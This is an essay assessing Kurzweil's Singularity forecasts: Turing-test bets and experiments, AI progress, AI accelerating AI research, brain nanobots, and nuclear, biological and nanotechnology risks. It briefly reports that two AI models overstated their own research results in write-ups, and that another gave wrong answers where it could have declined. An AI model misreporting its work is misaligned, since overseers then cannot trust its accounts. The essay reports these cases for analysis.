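Alan Turing left many details of his test open, including how long it should last and how expert the judges should be. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, specified them for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who says that no machine will pass by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000, and the proceeds go to a charity of the winner's choice.

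1. Three judges exchange text messages with one computer and three people, known as foils. Each judge spends two hours with each candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews.
2. All four candidates try to seem human, and they may invent their life stories.
3. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is human or machine, and ranks the four from least to most human.
4. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. Its median rank must also equal or beat the median rank of at least two foils.

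The ranking rule makes the test stricter than it first appears, because even a machine that nobody could tell from the foils would sometimes rank below two of them by chance, as would a real person in its place. The rules leave other matters to a three-member committee. Kurzweil and Kapor each have a seat and choose the third member together. The committee appoints the judges, so it could pick people skilled at exposing AI. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass.

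The bet is still open as of December 2026. Kurzweil could have tried to claim victory in 2014, when contest organisers announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its gaps in knowledge and English. Kurzweil tried it, found it lacking and published the transcript. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine properly passed the test.

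### The Turing-test experiments of 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent success came from the University of California San Diego. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had each interrogator chat with a person and an AI system side by side and decide which was the person. Nearly 500 people took part, some students and the rest recruited online. Conversations lasted five minutes in the main experiments.

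The AI's instructions made a large difference. In the successful version, the researchers told it to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked each system as the human, with figures from UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. A system indistinguishable from a person would score 50 percent.

| System | With the persona | Without it |
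|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | not tested | 23% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) notes that because the models depend on elaborate prompts, it is hard to know how much credit belongs to the model and how much to the person who wrote the prompt. The study found that a leading model could also pass in Finland, and concluded that results depend partly on how well the judges understand AI.

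*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's 1950 description more closely and got the opposite result. Turing had proposed comparing two games, one in which a computer imitates a person and one in which a man imitates a woman. The computer passes if interrogators do no better against it than against the man. The researchers ran 37 trials of each game at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, with no time limit. Interrogators correctly identified the man and woman in 16 trials, or 43 percent, and the computer in 36, or 97 percent. They took about 14 minutes on average to judge the computer and 24 to judge the man and woman.

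Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier successes, but in their own data the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. They also used an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, and told it to write formally, whereas the San Diego team's persona used slang. The San Diego team's 15-minute replication, whose results Temtsin and colleagues report, is a better check. In 396 games, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time and LLaMa 56 percent. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which was no longer available, so the drop in score could be due to either the new model or the extra time.

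Speech was harder to fake, at least in early 2026. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged spoken dialogues correctly about 73 percent of the time.

All these experiments concern the weakest version of the 2029 forecast, and the positive ones show that AI can already pass for human in a short text chat. They don't settle the Kapor bet, whose judges will have two hours. In a five-minute game split between two conversations, an interrogator has only about two and a half minutes with the machine.

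### Where the date stands in December 2026

Evidence for the more demanding versions has to come from the work AI can do. In mathematics, AI has gone beyond what Kurzweil's definition requires, with results that an intelligent human can't normally produce. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

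AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They do worse when a task has no clear target. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Some leading models also guess when they don't know. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, found that when GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer a factual question correctly, 59 percent of the time it had given a wrong answer instead of declining.

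These gaps differ from the ones Kurzweil listed, which were contextual memory, common sense and social interaction. The Turing-test results suggest that social interaction is no longer much of an obstacle, at least in short exchanges. Judging which research is worth doing and admitting ignorance now look harder. Both are cognitive tasks that capable people perform, so AI does not yet fully meet his definition of human-level AI.

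Forecasters have moved much closer to Kurzweil's date of 2029. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts put human-level AI at around 2060. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the consensus moved from the 2040s or 2050s to 2029 by May 2022. Barnett (2020) asked the site's users about the Kapor bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 they gave the machine an 85 percent chance of winning. Their median date for passing a long test with well-informed, adversarial judges was May 2029.

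Those estimates predate the mathematical results of 2026, and recent forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of predictions and found that even AI experts had expected too little. Kurzweil's forecast therefore looks likely to come true on time if judged by the Turing test, and has a good chance if judged by cognitive tasks. The literal claim that AI will do everything any human can is less likely to hold, because one persistent weakness would make it false.

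### AI that improves AI

Kurzweil thinks the most important ability AI still lacked when he wrote was developing its own software. Once AI could do this without people slowing the work, it could go through the cycle of self-improvement that I. J. Good described. In a passage that The New Republic quotes, he says AI theorists jokingly call this "foom", like a comic-book sound effect for progress "whizzing off the far end of the graph." He doesn't expect this to happen instantly, because hardware and real-world data would still limit its speed.

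METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

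Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But the following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

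The two companies may differ in how they use AI or measure progress. Amdahl's law also explains how AI can write most of the code without speeding up research by much. If programming takes half the time in a research project, making it instantaneous only doubles the pace, because people still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results.

Even the doubling at Anthropic isn't yet "foom", a runaway in which each improvement makes the next one come sooner and research keeps speeding up. A better tool can also speed up research once and leave it at the new pace, and a single comparison between two periods can't distinguish these cases. If METR repeated its estimate in 2027 and found progress four or eight times as fast as in the earlier period, Kurzweil's picture would have much stronger support.

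## How nanobots are supposed to join the brain to the cloud

Superhuman AI alone would not change people's brains, so Kurzweil's Singularity also needs hardware to connect the two. He expects nanobots to travel through the bloodstream to the brain, exchange signals with neurons in the neocortex, and relay those signals wirelessly to computers that simulate additional neocortex.

### The proposal and its dates

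In an interview with the writer Martin Ford, published in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, Kurzweil says the nanobots will first have a medical use, extending the immune system. He says they will then enter the brain and create virtual reality from inside the nervous system. He considers the link to the cloud their most important use. In his theory, higher layers of the neocortex handle more abstract ideas, so adding layers above them in the cloud should allow thoughts more abstract than any person can have now.

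The 2024 book gives these dates.

| Stage | Kurzweil's date |
|---|---|
| Simple brain–computer interfaces affect daily life as smartphones do now | by about 2034 |
| Engineers build devices atom by atom | 2030s |
| Nanobots connect the upper neocortex to the cloud | 2030s |
| Human thinking becomes largely nonbiological | late 2030s |
| Nanobots copy a living person's memories and personality | early 2040s |
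| The extended mind has millions of times its biological capacity | 2045 |

Some of these dates are later than in Kurzweil's earlier forecasts. *The Singularity is Far*, by the neuroscientist David Linden (2011), quotes him as expecting nanobots to create virtual reality inside the brain by the late 2020s, and brain uploading by the late 2030s. Kurzweil hasn't changed the date for the full merger, so fewer years now separate the first brain nanobots from the Singularity.

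Kurzweil said in a keynote, reported in CRN's *Need More Brainpower?*, that he has 300 million neocortical modules but that a cloud connection would let him use a billion for a few seconds when he needed them. People would read books and learn languages faster, and he thinks they would also become funnier and more loving. Nathaniel Rich (2024), reviewing the book in The New York Times, lists virtual trips up Mount Everest, to the opera and to the beach among the benefits. Kurzweil also predicts art that puts a character's raw, wordless thoughts directly into the audience's brains. Rich objects that artists do the opposite, turning vague thoughts into something specific and clear.

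Kurzweil's largest claim is that the next addition to the neocortex will bring a leap similar to the last one, about two million years ago, when our ancestors gained more neocortex and became human. This analogy is hard to assess because the larger brain evolved together with the body, the senses and social life over a very long time, and adding neurons does not by itself make them useful.

Providing the computing power in the cloud is easier than solving the problems inside the skull. Kurzweil projects that by 2053, $1,000 will buy about 7 million times the computing power of an unenhanced brain, which requires only that the current trend continue.

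### From the blood into the brain

Kurzweil's descriptions of the robots' size are hard to reconcile. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes him describing "robots the size of molecules" that enter the brain noninvasively through the capillaries, the narrowest blood vessels. Linden gives Kurzweil's figure as seven microns, or seven thousandths of a millimetre, which is thousands of times wider than a small molecule. The larger size is more plausible for a machine with the sensors, manipulators, computer and transmitter that the 2024 book gives its medical nanorobots.

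A robot seven microns wide would be a tight fit in capillaries, which are mostly five to ten microns wide. Red blood cells fold to get through the narrow ones, but the book's robots have parts made of diamondoid, a rigid material with the structure of diamond. A rigid robot of that size could get stuck and cut off blood to the tissue beyond it. A robot one micron wide would pass easily, but it would have less than a three-hundredth of the volume for equipment.

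The nanobot would then have to leave the bloodstream. The cells lining the brain's capillaries form a tight seal, the blood–brain barrier, which keeps out most drugs and anything as large as a robot. The tissue beyond the barrier has hardly any empty space. Linden compares the robot to a Volkswagen Beetle entering a multi-storey car park full of SUVs parked half an inch apart, with vital cables running through the gaps. He asks how it could get anywhere without leaving "a trail of destruction in its wake." It would also have to evade microglia, the brain's immune cells, which attack and engulf foreign objects.

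One way around these problems is to stay in the blood vessels, since almost every neuron lies within about 20 microns of a capillary. The company Synchron already does this with a much larger device, the Stentrode. It is a mesh tube with 16 electrodes that doctors thread up through the jugular vein and leave in a large vein beside the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. In a US trial that reported in 2024, six people with severe paralysis used it for a year, and none died or suffered lasting new disability because of the device. It turned their attempts to move into clicks on a computer. The Stentrode can pick up useful signals without entering brain tissue, but from inside a large vein each electrode detects the blended activity of many thousands of neurons, which is far less detail than Kurzweil's plan needs.

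The experiment closest to his proposal delivered working electronics to the brains of mice by injection, without surgery. In 2025 Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT attached light-powered electronic devices, each smaller than a cell, to monocytes, a type of white blood cell that can cross the blood–brain barrier. Injected into a vein, the monocytes carried the devices to an inflamed part of the brain. Near-infrared light then switched the devices on, and they stimulated neurons to within about 30 microns of the target.

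The MIT devices still do much less than Kurzweil's nanobots would. They can stimulate neurons but can't record from them or send data. They also go where inflammation attracts the monocytes, whereas Kurzweil's nanobots would have to spread through a healthy neocortex. Causing inflammation throughout the brain to attract the monocytes would be dangerous.

Other groups have built small robots that can be steered or act on their own, but these are much too big. At ETH Zurich, Fabian Landers and colleagues (2025) used magnets to guide a dissolving capsule through models of human blood vessels, and tested it in pigs and sheep. It delivered its drug to the right place in more than 95 percent of trials. The capsule is designed for the brain's larger vessels, and magnets outside the body move it. In 2025, engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan reported a robot that carries its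 own computer, senses temperature and swims without outside control. It measures roughly 200 by 300 by 50 microns, so its volume is more than ten thousand times that of a seven-micron sphere.

### Power and heat

The book's description of medical nanorobots includes only "possibly" a power supply. The robot from Pennsylvania and Michigan gives an idea of what they would need. It runs on about 75 nanowatts (billionths of a watt), which it gets from light. If Kurzweil put one robot with that power consumption beside each of his 300 million neocortical modules, together they would use

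300,000,000 × 75 billionths of a watt ≈ 22 watts

The whole human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the robots would roughly double the heat that the blood has to carry away from it. Standard safety rules let an implant's surface get only about 2°C warmer than the body. A billion robots would use 75 watts. To keep the extra heat to one watt, each of the billion would have to run on one nanowatt, 1/75 of what the current machine uses. Each would also have to record from neurons and transmit data on that power, which the current machine doesn't do.

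A 75-fold improvement in efficiency isn't absurd by the standards of electronics, and a neuron runs on about a fifth of a nanowatt. Getting energy to the robots is a separate problem. Light from outside the head fades within a few millimetres to centimetres of tissue, so it can't supply the deeper folds of a human brain the way it can supply a mouse's brain. Robots could perhaps burn sugar from the blood, as cells do, but nobody has shown this in a small enough device.

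### What implants can do in people

Surgeons have had much better results with the simpler method of opening the skull and putting electrodes in or on the brain. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported on a 45-year-old man with ALS, a nerve disease that had left him almost unable to speak intelligibly. They placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tried to talk, a computer turned the signals into text, using a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Over more than eight months, it got 97.5 percent of words right at about 32 words per minute, compared with around 150 in ordinary conversation.

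Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, puts 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads that a surgical robot inserts into the brain. By January 2026 it had enrolled 21 people in its trials, most of whom use the implant to control a computer. Its first user, Noland Arbaugh, lost most of his working electrodes in the first weeks when the threads slipped out. After the company changed its software, he reached about eight bits per second in a cursor test, close to what a person can do with a mouse.

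Both devices read movements that the user attempts or imagines, which is far from reading thought. A 2025 study by Erin Kunz and colleagues at Stanford came closer. Four people with paralysis imagined saying sentences without trying to speak, and the system correctly identified up to 74 percent of the words. But these people had already put their thoughts into words. The abstract ideas that Kurzweil wants to extend come before that step, and nobody knows how to read them.

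According to The New Republic, Kurzweil regrets in the 2024 book that Meta stopped work on a "brain wave–language translator", whose prototype he credits with 97 percent accuracy in predicting the words users were thinking. That figure matches a 2020 experiment at the University of California, San Francisco, in which four epilepsy patients read aloud from sets of no more than 50 sentences. If he means this experiment, the participants were speaking the words, not just thinking them, and the program had a short list of sentences to learn. The later work at Davis is much better evidence for his case.

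Sending information into the brain is harder than reading it out. Electrical stimulation of the visual cortex makes people see spots of light, and in 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues in Spain reported that a woman who had been blind for 16 years could recognise some letters and simple shapes through an implant with 96 electrodes. But full-immersion virtual reality, which Kurzweil's dates put about a decade away, would need to control all the senses in fine detail and block the real signals too.

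### A thousand channels and sixteen billion neurons

The human cerebral cortex, nearly all of which is neocortex, has about 16 billion neurons. If each of Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes recorded one neuron, the implant would record one in every 15.6 million.

The gap closes quickly if the number of channels doubles often enough. In 2004 the first participant in the BrainGate trials received an implant with 96 electrodes, and the first Neuralink user received 1,024 in 2024. That is about 3.4 doublings in twenty years, or one every six years. A 2011 survey by Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found a similar pace in laboratory research, where the number of neurons recorded at once doubled roughly every seven years.

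The table starts from 1,024 channels at the end of 2026 and shows how often the number would have to double to reach three targets by the end of the 2030s.

| Target | Doublings | Doubling time needed | Date at one doubling every six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million neurons | 10 | 16 months | mid-2080s |
| One channel for each of 300 million modules | 18 | 9 months | mid-2130s |
| All 16 billion cortical neurons | 24 | 6–7 months | about 2170 |

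The first target comes from a programme Kurzweil cites, Neural Engineering System Design, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It aimed for an interface that could record from a million neurons and stimulate 100,000. In late 2025, one of the teams it funded, led by Ken Shepard at Columbia University, described its device in a paper. The device is a chip thinner than a human hair that lies on the surface of the brain. It has 65,536 electrodes but can record from only 1,024 at a time, and the published tests were in pigs and monkeys.

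Kurzweil's connection might not need every neuron, because he wants to link only the upper levels of the neocortex. He may have in mind one channel per module, but even that would require a shorter doubling time than computing has achieved. He could reply that nanobots are a new technology and needn't progress at the old one's pace. The Columbia chip supports this to some extent, since ordinary chip manufacturing gave it 64 times as many electrodes as Neuralink's device in one step. Once someone can make a working brain nanobot, making millions more could be cheap. But a surgeon can place all of a chip's electrodes in one operation, and they stay there, while each nanobot has to reach its own place in the tissue.

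Another way to record from more neurons is to use microscopes, which scientists have used to record from about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex at once. They genetically alter the neurons to glow when active and replace part of the skull with a window. The method is powerful for studying brains, but it's hard to imagine healthy people accepting it.

### Getting the signals out, and the devices

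If 300 million nanobots each sent one bit a thousand times a second, enough to report whether a nearby neuron had just fired, they would send 300 billion bits per second in total. That is 3,000 times what the Columbia chip's wireless link carries, which is about 100 million bits per second. The nanobots could send far less by reporting only changes, since most cortical neurons are silent most of the time. Home internet connections of 10 billion bits per second already exist, and a thirtyfold increase by the 2030s is conceivable.

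Getting a signal through the first few millimetres of tissue is harder than sending it on to the data centre. Antennas work poorly when they are much smaller than the wavelength they send, and wavelengths short enough to suit a seven-micron robot mostly fade within a fraction of a millimetre of wet tissue. Nanobots would probably have to pass their signals to larger relay devices, also implanted in the head. Near-infrared light travels somewhat further. In 2025 a group led by Alyosha Molnar at Cornell used it in an implant about 300 microns long and 70 wide, which draws power from a laser and sends its recordings back as pulses of light. The implant worked in mice for more than a year. It is the closest device so far to the part of a nanobot that would read brain activity, but it has only one recording channel, is too large for a capillary and can't move.

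Users would also need a way to remove the devices if they malfunctioned, became obsolete or fell under someone else's control. Surgeons removed the Spanish volunteer's visual implant after six months, as planned. The Stentrode is harder to take out because the wall of the vein grows over it. Nanobots would be hard to remove completely because there would be so many of them. If 99.9 percent of a billion robots left the brain on command, a million would remain, and nobody knows what they would do to the tissue over several decades.

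Companies can also fail. Second Sight, which made an artificial retina for blind people, stopped supporting it around 2020, leaving more than 350 users with ageing devices in their eyes. People who had moved most of their thinking to a rented cloud service would have much more to lose. Nanobots could also be used as weapons, as Kurzweil discusses in the "Peril" chapter, which makes being able to remove them even more important.

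### Whether brains and AI could understand each other

Sam Kean raises a different objection in *The American Scholar*. He doubts that a brain could make any sense of what an AI sent it, even if the nanobots worked perfectly, and he draws his evidence from Kurzweil's book. In 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat two human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* One clue described a body with 736 members from seven parties, elected every five years. Watson correctly answered "European Parliament", but its third choice was "universal suffrage", which isn't a body. Kurzweil concluded that Watson's thinking was "quite alien to our own."

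Kean asks whether joining two such different systems would produce only "an incoherent jumble", or damage the brain the way a European socket can damage an American appliance. He says building AI that resembles the brain would avoid the problem, but Kurzweil admits that scientists have only a vague idea of how human thinking works.

The speech implants are the best reply. The software in the Davis trial translates brain activity into words without working like a brain. A neural network learned which patterns of activity go with which speech sounds, and a language model turns those sounds into likely words. This also helps answer Linden's objection that data about the brain grows exponentially while understanding grows slowly, because the engineers needed plenty of data but no theory of how the brain produces speech. Kurzweil likewise writes of neural networks, in a passage on Goodreads' *The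 Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*, that their method "allows you to solve problems without understanding them."

The brain can also learn from experience to translate a device's signals, with no prior knowledge of its code. A cochlear implant, for example, replaces the inner ear's thousands of sensory cells with about 20 electrodes. At first many users hear something robotic or unintelligible, but after months of practice most can follow speech.

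Kurzweil also points to memory implants that partly replace the hippocampus, a region the brain needs to form new memories. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded the patterns that appeared in eight epilepsy patients' hippocampi when they remembered something correctly. Playing similar patterns back through the electrodes improved the patients' scores on memory tests by about 35 percent. "Replace" is too strong a word, since the device helped the patients' own hippocampi to remember. But the result shows that artificial signals can assist a mental process, not just a sense or a muscle.

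These successes only partly answer Kean, because in every case the engineers or the user's brain could check the result. When a man tries to say a sentence shown on a screen, the researchers know the right output and can train the software on thousands of examples. A cochlear implant user can compare the new sound with the movement of a speaker's lips. There is no right answer to train on for an abstract thought that no human has had. The hippocampus experiment avoided this problem only by copying each patient's own patterns, so it couldn't have given anyone a memory of something they hadn't seen.

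Kurzweil's original design addressed the difficulty by filling the cloud with simulated copies of the module that makes up the neocortex. The two halves would then work alike, and the biological half could use the new layers as an extension of itself. But AI has since developed differently, and an engineer connecting a transformer to a brain in the 2030s would be joining two very different systems. So the rapid progress that makes Kurzweil's 2029 date look plausible doesn't bring his 2045 date much closer, unless AI also leads to an understanding of how the neocortex represents ideas. That may happen, but it would be a separate scientific discovery.

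A more modest merger wouldn't need the discovery. An implant that reads inner speech and replies with a voice in the user's ear might be enough for the quicker replacement for a phone that Kurzweil described to Science Friday. It could work with a few thousand channels, and parts of it already exist. It would be very useful to people who can't speak or move, but the gain for everyone else might be small. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister at Caltech estimated in 2024 that human behaviour, from typing to solving puzzles, runs at only about ten bits per second. If thinking itself is that slow, the brain would limit the exchange however fast the connection was. The user would also still be talking with a separate machine, and Kurzweil's promise that AI will be an extension of people and not a competitor depends on a closer connection than that.

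### Who the merged person would be

Kurzweil discusses identity using the Ship of Theseus, an ancient puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after sailors replace its planks one by one. In a passage on Goodreads, he argues that brains already renew themselves this way. Half of a neuron's mitochondria turn over in a month, and some receptors last only hours. By this reasoning, a person should also survive gradual replacement by artificial parts. But natural turnover replaces each part with another of the same kind, so the argument assumes that only the pattern matters, not the material.

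Copying is harder to defend. If nanobots scanned a living person, the original and the copy would start to have different experiences, so they would seem to be two people. Kurzweil suggests that one consciousness "may somehow encompass all copies", but offers no way to check this. The merger avoids this puzzle because the original brain stays in use, but it has another. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* raises the question of who you are if part of your identity is stored in the cloud.

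Kurzweil bases his answer on panprotopsychism, which he takes from the philosopher David Chalmers. According to the Cato Institute review, he treats consciousness as a basic force of the universe that complex information processing "awakens". In this view, silicon could awaken it as well as neurons could.

Kurzweil's hopes for nanobots are partly personal. In 2016 he began building a chatbot from the writings of his father, Fredric, a musician who died in 1970. According to Michigan Public (2023), the work involved digitising thousands of documents, including lecture notes and love letters. Kushner reports in *How A.I. Could Reincarnate Your Dead Grandparents — or Wipe Out Your Kids* that when Kurzweil asked the chatbot what it loved most about music, it replied, "The connection to human feelings." He hopes nanobots will one day add DNA from his father's grave and memories from his own brain.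 But those memories record how his father seemed to him, and they are no evidence that anyone is having his father's experiences.

Reviewing the book for Nature in *Silicon Valley is cheerleading the prospect of human–AI hybrids*, Àlex Gómez-Marín (2024) rejects the idea that a chatbot that acts exactly like you is you. He writes that consciousness is not "a computer function". He suspects that Kurzweil ignores quantum processes in the brain because they would upset his theory, but Gómez-Marín doesn't show that these processes matter. Sarosiek (2025) argues more fully in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* that experience depends on a living body that can feel and be harmed. This argument counts more against uploading a mind than against the merger, because a person with nanobots in the brain would still have a body.

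## Nuclear, biological and nanotechnology dangers in the "Peril" chapter

In "Peril", Kurzweil considers four dangers that could end civilisation before the merger: nuclear weapons, biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. For each of the first three, he names a threat and then a newer technology that should defend against it. AI that pursues the wrong goals doesn't fit this pattern well, because nothing more advanced is available to stop it. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an essay adapted from the book, Kurzweil (2024) concludes that people should be "cautiously optimistic", since AI will create new threats but also make people much better at dealing with them. He already held this view in 2003, when he said in the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* that defensive technologies "will grow along with the dangers."

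### Nuclear weapons and false alarms

The world had 64,449 active nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 9,440 now, according to figures from the book cited in the Cato Institute's review. The number fell by 85 percent because governments signed treaties and dismantled weapons as the Cold War ended, not because of any defensive technology. The decline has stopped. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 9,614 warheads in military stockpiles in January 2025, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

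Kurzweil is also encouraged that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In the essay he recalls that most people around him in his youth thought nuclear war almost inevitable, and he credits humanity's wisdom for avoiding it. But in his 2005 book he reports that President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between 33 and 50 percent. If Kennedy was right, humanity also avoided nuclear war largely through luck.

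Kurzweil proposes using AI to make command systems less prone to sensor errors. One such error occurred in 1983, when sunlight reflecting off clouds led a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false.

How much AI would help depends on how leaders respond to it. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and the chance of a false alarm is one in 10,000. About 99 percent of alarms are then false, and a sensible leader distrusts them. If AI makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, an alarm has an even chance of being real, and the leader may be far more willing to launch. The risk of an accidental war falls only if the leader's likelihood of launching in response to a false alarm rises less than a hundredfold.

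The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a related worry, that AI throughout the command system may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising a launch, but a person can still base that decision on a bad report. NTI (2025), a nuclear security nonprofit, likewise says keeping a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient".

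The Cato reviewer complains that Kurzweil ignores the possibility of advanced AI starting a nuclear war itself. This is a little unfair, because in the essay Kurzweil asks how much discretion an AI should have if people authorise it to stop an incoming attack, and notes that such a system could also be used to attack. But he doesn't say how to limit that discretion, so the reviewer is right that the hopeful part of the argument gets more attention. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would never hand such a decision to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgment. That is plausible for the launch order, but less reassuring when a leader's judgment already depends on what an AI has reported.

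### Engineered viruses and the one-day response

Kurzweil's main biological fear is a virus engineered to spread easily, kill most of the people it infects and stay hidden through a long incubation period. Natural viruses rarely combine all these traits. He worried about this in the 1980s but left it out of his first book to avoid giving anyone the idea. In 2005 he cited an estimate from Dark Winter, a war game at Johns Hopkins University, that an attack on three American cities with ordinary smallpox could kill a million people.

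The defence is a rapid-response system that would sequence a new virus in about a day and then quickly design drugs or vaccines against it. In a published lecture, *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2006) describes an early version that relied on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. He wanted the government to fund it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The Covid vaccines of 2020 used messenger RNA instead but followed much the same plan, going straight from a genetic sequence to a treatment.

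Viral sequencing has become faster. Kurzweil writes that it took fifteen years for HIV and 31 days for SARS in 2003. Saving a month can matter a great deal because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, they increase about a thousandfold in thirty days.

The rest of the response is much slower. The Covid vaccine took eleven months to go from design to authorisation. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to cut that to 100 days. If cases doubled every three days, they could still double 33 times in that period, enough in principle to turn one case into 8.6 billion. Real epidemics slow down well before then, partly because people stay at home and wear masks. Such measures would have to hold back an engineered virus until a vaccine was ready, and a long incubation period would make that harder. Kurzweil partly credits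 quarantine and masks with containing SARS, whose victims fell ill soon enough for doctors to find them.

### Gray goo and the arithmetic of replication

Gray goo is a mass of runaway nanobots that turn living things into copies of themselves. Kurzweil thinks that useful nanotechnology will need trillions of robots and that self-replication is the practical way to make so many. The leading designs use a lot of carbon, so plants and animals would supply both building material and energy.

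In the 2005 book, Kurzweil works out how quickly one such nanobot could consume the biosphere. He assumes that living matter contains 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and that each nanobot uses a million of them.

10⁴⁵ ÷ 10⁶ = 10³⁹ ≈ 2¹³⁰

So 130 doublings would be enough. At 100 seconds each, they would take about three and a half hours.

The 100-second copying time comes from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. The fastest bacteria take fifteen to twenty minutes to copy themselves. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimates that the simplest replicator would have about 70 million atoms. His estimate of the carbon in living things is equivalent to about 5.5 × 10⁴⁰ atoms, which makes Kurzweil's carbon figure some 18,000 times too high. Because the growth is exponential, correcting this error removes only fourteen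 doublings, or 23 minutes.

Travel time matters much more. Nanobots are too small to move fast under their own power, so the wind would have to carry them. Freitas calculates that nanobots released at a single point would take about a month to cover the Earth. People would see the damage spreading and could respond.

Kurzweil's worst case avoids this delay. The nanobots first spread around the world for several weeks, using only one in every thousand trillion carbon atoms in living matter. On Freitas's figures, that would be roughly a kilogram of nanobots for the whole planet, or more than a thousand per square metre, all too small to see. A signal then sets them replicating where they are, and they consume all the carbon in living matter in 50 doublings, which take about 90 minutes. After the first 40 doublings, more than an hour in, they would have used only a thousandth of that carbon.

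Waste heat makes the 90-minute figure unrealistic. Building anything from living matter releases energy, and Freitas finds that replicators of foreseeable efficiency would burn their own food supply if they worked that fast. To keep the Earth's average surface temperature below 27°C, the last seventeen doublings would have to take about seven months. Even if the attackers were willing to boil the planet, those doublings would take weeks. Freitas concludes that, with careful monitoring, every scenario he examined could be detected early.

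This gives defenders more time, but not enough to invent a defence from nothing. Heat wouldn't slow the early doublings, so there could be 50 million tonnes of nanobots within an hour of the signal. If defensive nanobots start from the same number as the attackers did and also double every 100 seconds, but begin late, the attackers will always outnumber them by a factor of 2^(delay ÷ 100 seconds).

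| Delay before the defence starts | Doublings missed | Attackers for each defender |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 1 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 64 |
| 30 minutes | 18 | 262,144 |
| 50 minutes | 30 | 1.07 billion |

### Blue goo

Kurzweil calls the defence "blue goo", a worldwide immune system of nanobots that find and destroy hostile ones. He and Freitas disagree about whether the defenders would have to replicate. Freitas prefers to station factories around the world in advance to make defenders that can't copy themselves. Kurzweil thinks this would work at first, but that replicating attackers would eventually overwhelm it. If a fixed number of defenders outnumbered the attackers a million to one, the attackers would catch up after doubling twenty times, which would take 33 minutes.

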